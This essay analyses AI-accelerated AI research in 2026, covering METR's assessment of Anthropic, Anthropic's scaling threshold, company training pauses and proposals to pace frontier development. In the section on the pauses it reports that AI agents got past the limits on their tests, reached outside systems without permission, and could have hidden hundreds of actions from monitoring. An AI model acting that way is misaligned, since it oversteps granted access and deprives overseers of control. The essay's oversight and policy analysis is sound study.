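If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. People already use small tests, so a *fixed* ability to predict from them doesn't remove the bottleneck. But an AI that kept getting better at predicting from small tests would, in effect, keep adding experimental compute. The outcome again depends on research judgement, which becomes more valuable as experiments become scarcer.

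Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure the elasticity by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The bottleneck would affect an AGI as well as a specialised research system, since general intelligence alone doesn't provide chips.

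### Revenue that buys chips

An AI company can also get more chips by buying them. Better models attract more customers, and the company can use their payments to buy more computing power and train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, and it can operate within one company or across the whole economy.

Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in capability increases revenue by 2 per cent, that the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, and that 1 per cent more chips raises capability by 0.6 per cent. Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the loop, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Each time the company's stock of chips doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15 per cent. If 1 per cent more chips raised capability by only 0.4 per cent, the strength of the loop would be 0.8, and the growth rate would fall by about 13 per cent with each doubling.

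AI does no research in this loop. Capabilities could still accelerate if people wrote all the code, or if the company trained ever larger models with the same algorithms. So when a company is getting more computing power, as Anthropic is, faster improvement in its models doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up the research.

This kind of runaway stretches the meaning of "intelligence explosion", because revenue from the AI funds its successor but the AI doesn't help design it. It also depends more on breadth. An AI that could only improve algorithms might sustain a software explosion, but few people would pay for it. The economic loop needs AI that is useful to many customers. That doesn't require AGI, since companies already earn billions from models that many people wouldn't call AGI.

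The economic loop can also combine with automated research. For example, AI's help with research might contribute 0.6 after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which is too little on its own to sustain an acceleration. Revenue spent on training might add 0.3, and revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the combined total of 1.1 is enough. Estimates that assume fixed hardware, including Tadepalli's, may therefore underestimate the potential for acceleration over several years, because companies have time to install more chips.

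The revenue from each improvement is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors have funded most of their spending. The loop therefore depends on what investors expect future models to earn, and it could weaken suddenly if they lost confidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Competition could also weaken the loop by forcing companies to sell better models at lower prices.

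The supply of chips is another limit. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A single company can grow this fast by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Anthropic and Google now rent some of their chips from SpaceX. But Epoch AI argues that for the leading companies to keep scaling up, the world would have to build computing capacity faster than it does now. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would exceed $80 trillion after four years, more than half of the world's current annual output.

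Developers also have to turn the money into working data centres, which need land, electricity and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

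## Anthropic in 2026: measured acceleration with people still directing the work

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is an unusually detailed outside check on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. People still directed the research, so Anthropic's record can help show whether AI research speeds up before any AI system can replace the researchers.

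### How much of the work Claude does

The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Merging adds a change to a company's shared code, so the figure excludes rejected drafts.

Claude's share of the code isn't its share of the research, because engineers do more than write code. If they spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and Claude takes over 80 per cent of that writing, they save 32 per cent of their time, which makes them about 1.5 times as productive. The gain is smaller if they spend some of the saved time checking Claude's work, and larger if Claude also writes useful programs that nobody would otherwise have had time to write.

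In September, Anthropic published a more relevant measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may have misjudged who led it. This would make the trend misleading only if their bias had changed a lot between the two months. If they had overstated Claude's share threefold in both months, the true share would still have risen from below 0.3 per cent to about 9 per cent.

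Claude can lead a quarter of the tasks, but it doesn't run the laboratory. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusion similarly, writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

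### METR's access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that donations fund METR.

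The data covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training them between July and October. Without data on these models, an outside observer would have seen only part of Anthropic's progress that year.

### Twice the earlier rate

METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

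An invented starting rate illustrates the size of this change. If scores on Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year, and each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, as it does on Epoch's index, the old pace was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 4.7 every year. At 19 points a year, the multiplier would be about 19. In compute terms, progress was already exponential at the old rate, and its growth rate has since increased.

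The estimate varies a good deal with the choice of models and methods.

| Comparison | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| The same index with newer, unreleased models added | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

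Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case its own results may be the better guide. METR's overall judgement was "about twice", but it said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

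The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year brought 12 points instead of 10, a 19-point year would be only about 1.6 times as fast as normal.

The estimate could be too high because the index is biased towards tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports that it could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

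The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's apparent surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the finding.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

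METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times.

The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in *training* compute, the obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have grown. If it had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have added about the same number of index points each year, and so could not explain why the yearly gain increased.

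That reply does not cover what additional chips did elsewhere in the company. More chips for experiments could let Anthropic test more ideas, even if its training runs kept to the old trend. This gain should fall within the roughly 20 per cent that METR attributes to causes other than AI. Gains from chips that run more copies of Claude are harder to classify, because the extra help comes from AI but depends on extra computing power.

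AI may also have sustained an acceleration that it did not start. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR likewise thinks other factors probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration and that AI's contribution has grown since.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as assumed earlier, even a real twelvefold gain for individuals would raise the company's total effort by a factor of only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

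### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

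McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is plausible, since any rival would value a method that speeds up AI research. He said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

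Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to care about the report. Investors might welcome rapid progress but worry about a company that was losing control of its own research. METR's disclosures partly protect readers from a misleading selection of evidence, but readers still have to trust a small team's interpretation of data that the team itself found ambiguous.

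The missing evidence matters most for predicting further progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and had no confidence in the conclusion, Infobae reports. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so the report does little to address the worry that a shortage of experiments will limit progress once AI labour is plentiful.

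### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can reach it in either of two ways. It might develop a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or it might observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress that meets these conditions:

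- Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would make in two at its baseline. It compares the new pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

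Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and the policy distinguishes between the two. But AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling. A pace of exactly twice the baseline, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, could meet the first two conditions.

Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration had been close to a factor of 2 for months. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the factor was less than 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Readers of the public version couldn't have known the figure was that close to 2. No available measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

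In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Anthropic estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. After reading METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work.

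On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers.

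As Zinner points out, these statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected pace of research. Relying on expectations is useful because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't examine the forecasts. Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind, and METR lists forecasts for such models among the material it couldn't share.

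The two ways of reaching the threshold match a distinction often missed in arguments about AGI, between accelerating research and fully automating it. Anthropic expects the pace of its research to double while it still has no model that can replace its staff. In May, METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Loosemore and Goertzel also overlooked it, expecting "just growth as usual" until an AGI took over the research.

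Their claim about what starts an intelligence explosion could still be right, because the acceleration at Anthropic might not lead to one. The case also can't show that a narrow research system would be enough, since Claude, like the models behind AlphaEvolve, has very broad abilities.

### Research automation at other companies

OpenAI reports a similar division of work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. For every eight hours its research staff work, AI agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort, whereas in June the agents' total was still below the human one. These figures measure effort, and a day of an agent's work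 may achieve less than a day of a person's. Agents took on more of the work at several stages of research between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI linked this to both greater use of its coding agents and more computing power, and it is hard to separate their effects. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that current models can carry out research projects. But in a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company said that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". Google DeepMind supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, but that doesn't show how much of DeepMind's own research is done by AI.

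### Whether the pace is still rising

Ramez Naam objects to talk of an intelligence explosion because the rate of progress has not kept climbing. Anthropic could benefit enormously from a single jump to a higher rate, but in an intelligence explosion the rate would keep rising.

Naam made this argument in September, before METR published its data on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump around the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

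They don't seem to rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times, a small change compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both figures are also averages over the period since October 2025, and an average can't reveal whether the pace kept rising within that period. Using the same invented starting rate of 10 index points a year, two very different futures fit the estimate so far:

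| Year to October | Points gained with one jump in pace | Points gained if the pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 19 | 19 |
| 2027 | 19 | 36 |
| 2028 | 19 | 69 |

Even if the pace kept rising, the acceleration might not be self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power has been growing too. METR's estimate also doesn't show whether each index point raises research productivity enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold of 15 per cent.

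thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. METR's figure of 1.9 measures the pace of progress, but full recursive self-improvement in this sense also requires AI to work without people. Anthropic could double its pace again while people still chose the direction of the research.

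Anthropic has probably achieved a large speed-up under human direction. This is not a runaway, though it might be an early part of one. McCandlish wrote that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. Another year of comparable results would help show whether it is, because the two columns in the table would be 17 points apart by October 2027.

But comparable results may be hard to get. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

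## The pauses of 2026 and the proposals to limit automated AI research

Less than four weeks after METR published its assessment, Anthropic postponed training its next model. OpenAI had already interrupted its training twice since the summer. If developers can stop when they choose, they have some control over whether an intelligence explosion happens. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, argued that an explosion becomes much more likely if companies decide to automate AI research, and that nothing forces people to build dangerous technology.

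### What the companies stopped

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
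| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

All but the last of these followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits on their tests or training and reached outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI said that it used its two-week pause in August to make its research environments more secure and to monitor more of what its models did. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

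Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also blocked internet access during training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

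Anthropic delayed a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and was not responding to an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

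### Whether these pauses slowed the feedback loop

A company that stops training a new model can still use its existing models to write code and run experiments. If final training runs take as small a share of Anthropic's research computing as they did of OpenAI's, delaying pretraining leaves most of the research unaffected and may even free some chips for experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

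The delay postpones the arrival of a better AI researcher. In Burtsev's terms, it lengthens one cycle of the loop without changing how many gains survive each cycle.

OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted the company as pausing both training and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and a model needs tools to do research. The pause therefore prevented OpenAI from using its most capable models for research, though it could still use weaker models and human staff.

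These cases show that a developer can interrupt the loop for days or weeks. They are weaker evidence that a developer could hold back an intelligence explosion, which might require a much longer stop when each week of research was more valuable than the last.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that developers slow down without stopping. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was also the name of a letter from July, and his essay links to it. He gave two reasons: the incident behind OpenAI's August pause, and a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His plan had three steps:

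1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

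Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he did not propose what the thresholds should be.

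The remaining part is a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and called it experimental.

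Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of the difference. In the earlier example of gains that could quadruple every year, an extra 14-day wait reduces annual growth to about 3.6-fold, 60 days to 2.8-fold and 90 days to 2.5-fold. Even the 90-day wait leaves the reproduction number at 2, so gains would still amplify.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. A rule that covers only "much more capable" models might also encourage companies to train new ones in small steps. The exemption for safety work could be large, because research into how models work internally helps make them safer but can also make them more capable.

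thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the outline but doubts that it has enough teeth. A company that wanted to could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. thezvi also writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Other proposals

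On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would move, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of even an AI designed to follow instructions if they could no longer understand its decisions.

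OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that AI should advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), he thought developers should coordinate a slowdown when they needed one, and that company policies might eventually have to become mandatory standards.

US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

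The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a very different rule in June, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but he argued that a leading company that claims to want this should be willing to give up its own advantage. The frontier could still advance under this rule, although Howard thought it would stand still by definition. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one and take the lead, and the old leader could then do the same with the rival's model. The rule would stop any one company from getting far ahead, but progress across the industry might speed up.

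| Proposal | What it would restrict | Part of the loop it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | None, but outsiders could check the other limits |
| Waiting period | How soon a new model can help to build the next | Speed |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Which models a company may train or use | Speed, and the resources that go into blocked models |
| Moving limit (Altman and Brockman) | How far AI may exceed people | Speed, once AI gets close to the limit |
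| Ban (Casar and Sanders) | AI beyond human control | Speed, which would fall to zero at that level |
| Howard's rule | The leader's use of its own best model | Autonomy at the leading company, and sharing between companies |

None of these restrictions was law at the start of December. Anthropic's policy already contained a threshold for accelerated research, but the company did not end its research when it met that threshold in November.

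None of them depends on whether a model counts as AGI either. A waiting period would apply to a model that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else, as long as the law's measure of capability reflected research skill.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball thinks some of these worries rest on confusing two processes, which he calls weak and strong recursion in "Iron Makes Iron", a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026). In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as he knows has never happened.

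Ball recently joined OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own. A rule that allowed weak recursion would suit OpenAI and its rivals, but his reasons don't depend on their interests.

Ball wants laws around the world to keep people in control of AI development, "not just in name but in actual fact", so he would restrict strong recursion. For weak recursion, he supports embedded evaluators, audits, strong cybersecurity and public incident reports, but not a ban. AI that is better at designing chemicals could help make weapons, but it could also produce new materials and cleaner ways to make existing ones. Every leading company also relies on AI systems to monitor its agents and help with alignment research, and Ball thinks that making AI safe might be impossible without such systems.

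Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured the pace of improvement on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, following objectives that managers have set.

Ball's historical examples offer limited reassurance, because better iron did not produce more metalworkers, whereas better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model also doesn't depend on who directs the work, so weak recursion could meet it for a while, until the tasks that people keep become the bottleneck. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. Research could therefore stay on the human-controlled side of his distinction and still lead to runaway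 progress.

Amodei also distinguishes AI that assists with development from AI that builds its successor without people. Unlike Ball, he would restrict some assistance, because his waiting period applies even when people direct every project.

### Whether human direction can become nominal

Suppose a research director reads 20 plans a week and spends two hours on each. If AI agents start to write 400 plans a week, the same 40 hours allow six minutes for each. The director can approve most of them unread, hire more reviewers or ask another AI to summarise them. Officially, a person still makes every decision, but the laboratory has moved towards strong recursion without anybody choosing to do so.

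Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. He thinks the process at Anthropic is getting closer to full autonomy. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun was less concerned, noting that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Both can be right, because a practice that was harmless when AI did 5% of the work may no longer be harmless when it does 95%.

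Some work already falls between Ball's two categories. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient circuits for quantum computers. It worked in much the same cycle as AlphaEvolve, with no human input between rounds. People who choose the problem and the scoring method direct the work in an important sense, even though they take no part in most of it.

People may also keep control through budgets. In his February commentary for FAI, Ball expected that dividing computing power between research projects would remain a matter of office politics and be much harder to automate than coding. A company can decide once a quarter how many chips each project gets, however fast the projects run. But this coarse control determines what the AI works on without ensuring that anyone understands what it has built. Managers may also come to rely on AI to tell them which projects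 deserve more chips.

Ball's line could work as a legal limit only if someone could distinguish real human direction from nominal direction. A laboratory could test its reviewers by slipping flawed plans among genuine ones and counting how many they caught. It could also record how often people reject or change the AI's proposals. A very low rate might mean that the proposals were excellent, so the planted flaws would be the better test, and embedded evaluators could run it.

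### The argument from competition

Even if people keep full control inside each company, competition may keep them from using it to slow down. A developer that stops alone falls behind without stopping the others, so every developer may carry on even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. On this argument, a runaway doesn't depend on any one developer's choice, because others will overtake any developer that holds back.

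The strength of the argument depends on how fast a lead grows. In the toy model used earlier, two identical developers have fully automated their research, and their first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If one stops completely for six weeks at the start, the other gains the efficiency advantage shown in the table.

| Returns to research (r) | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
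|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 per cent | 8 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1 | 17 per cent | 17 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 20 per cent | 35 per cent | 142 per cent |

The pause soon hardly matters if returns are low, but an early lead of six weeks becomes enormous if they are high enough for an explosion. Developers are therefore under the most pressure not to pause when a pause would be most useful. They don't know how high returns are, so a developer may race because it fears they are high, even if they are low.

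Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits this argument. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence because Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious, yet competition still changed what it would promise.

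OpenAI said that its September pause had weakened its competitive position, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of its rival Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with part of the recent speed-up in Gemini's releases, according to a 29 November Financial Times report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026).

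### Pauses under competition

Competition doesn't make it impossible for AI companies to pause. OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after weakening its pledge.

But the pauses were short and partial, and pausing is easier for a company that is doing well. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate when it announced its delay, so its decision is consistent with a policy of pausing only when it is in a strong position. We have yet to see a company stop for months while a rival overtakes it.

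Stopping may also harm developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of its announcement, according to Reuters, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week pause as a disaster. Racing can also cause delays. Fortune reports that OpenAI lost 25 days of some of its most important training in August and September because its safeguards had failed, and that the company said the August repairs came at "great cost". A developer that spends six weeks on security in advance might lose less time than one that has to stop after an incident.

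### Few companies and fewer states

If competition prevents a slowdown, a rule that binds every competitor would remove the obstacle. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had already designed one for companies in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Competitors might not be allowed to make such agreements without government support, which is why Amodei wants governments involved.

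Few companies would have to take part, because very few can afford the hardware. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to those few.

But this advantage could fade. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing about threefold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. The leading companies would have moved further ahead by then, but if a model like today's best is enough to automate much of AI research, many more organisations could eventually attempt it. Limits on a handful of companies would work for several years at most, unless they also covered the spread of better algorithms.

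A state can override a company's decision about deployment at short notice. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order did not restrict the company's own research, so it affected access to the models more than the speed of research.

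Coordination between states is less advanced. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the agreement doesn't commit either of them to slow down. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would get ahead, but he also cites AI's benefits and believes developers can build it safely. thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show how much his case depends on competition, since fear of being overtaken isn't a reason to oppose a pause that binds everyone.

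Such an agreement would need verification, and automated research is harder to observe than training. Inspectors could look for a large new training run at a data centre. But the chips that run automated researchers can also serve customers, and the two uses may look similar from outside. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, and companies have been reluctant to give that kind of access. An agreement that limited only large training runs would be easier to enforce, but each company could still automate its research with the models it already had.
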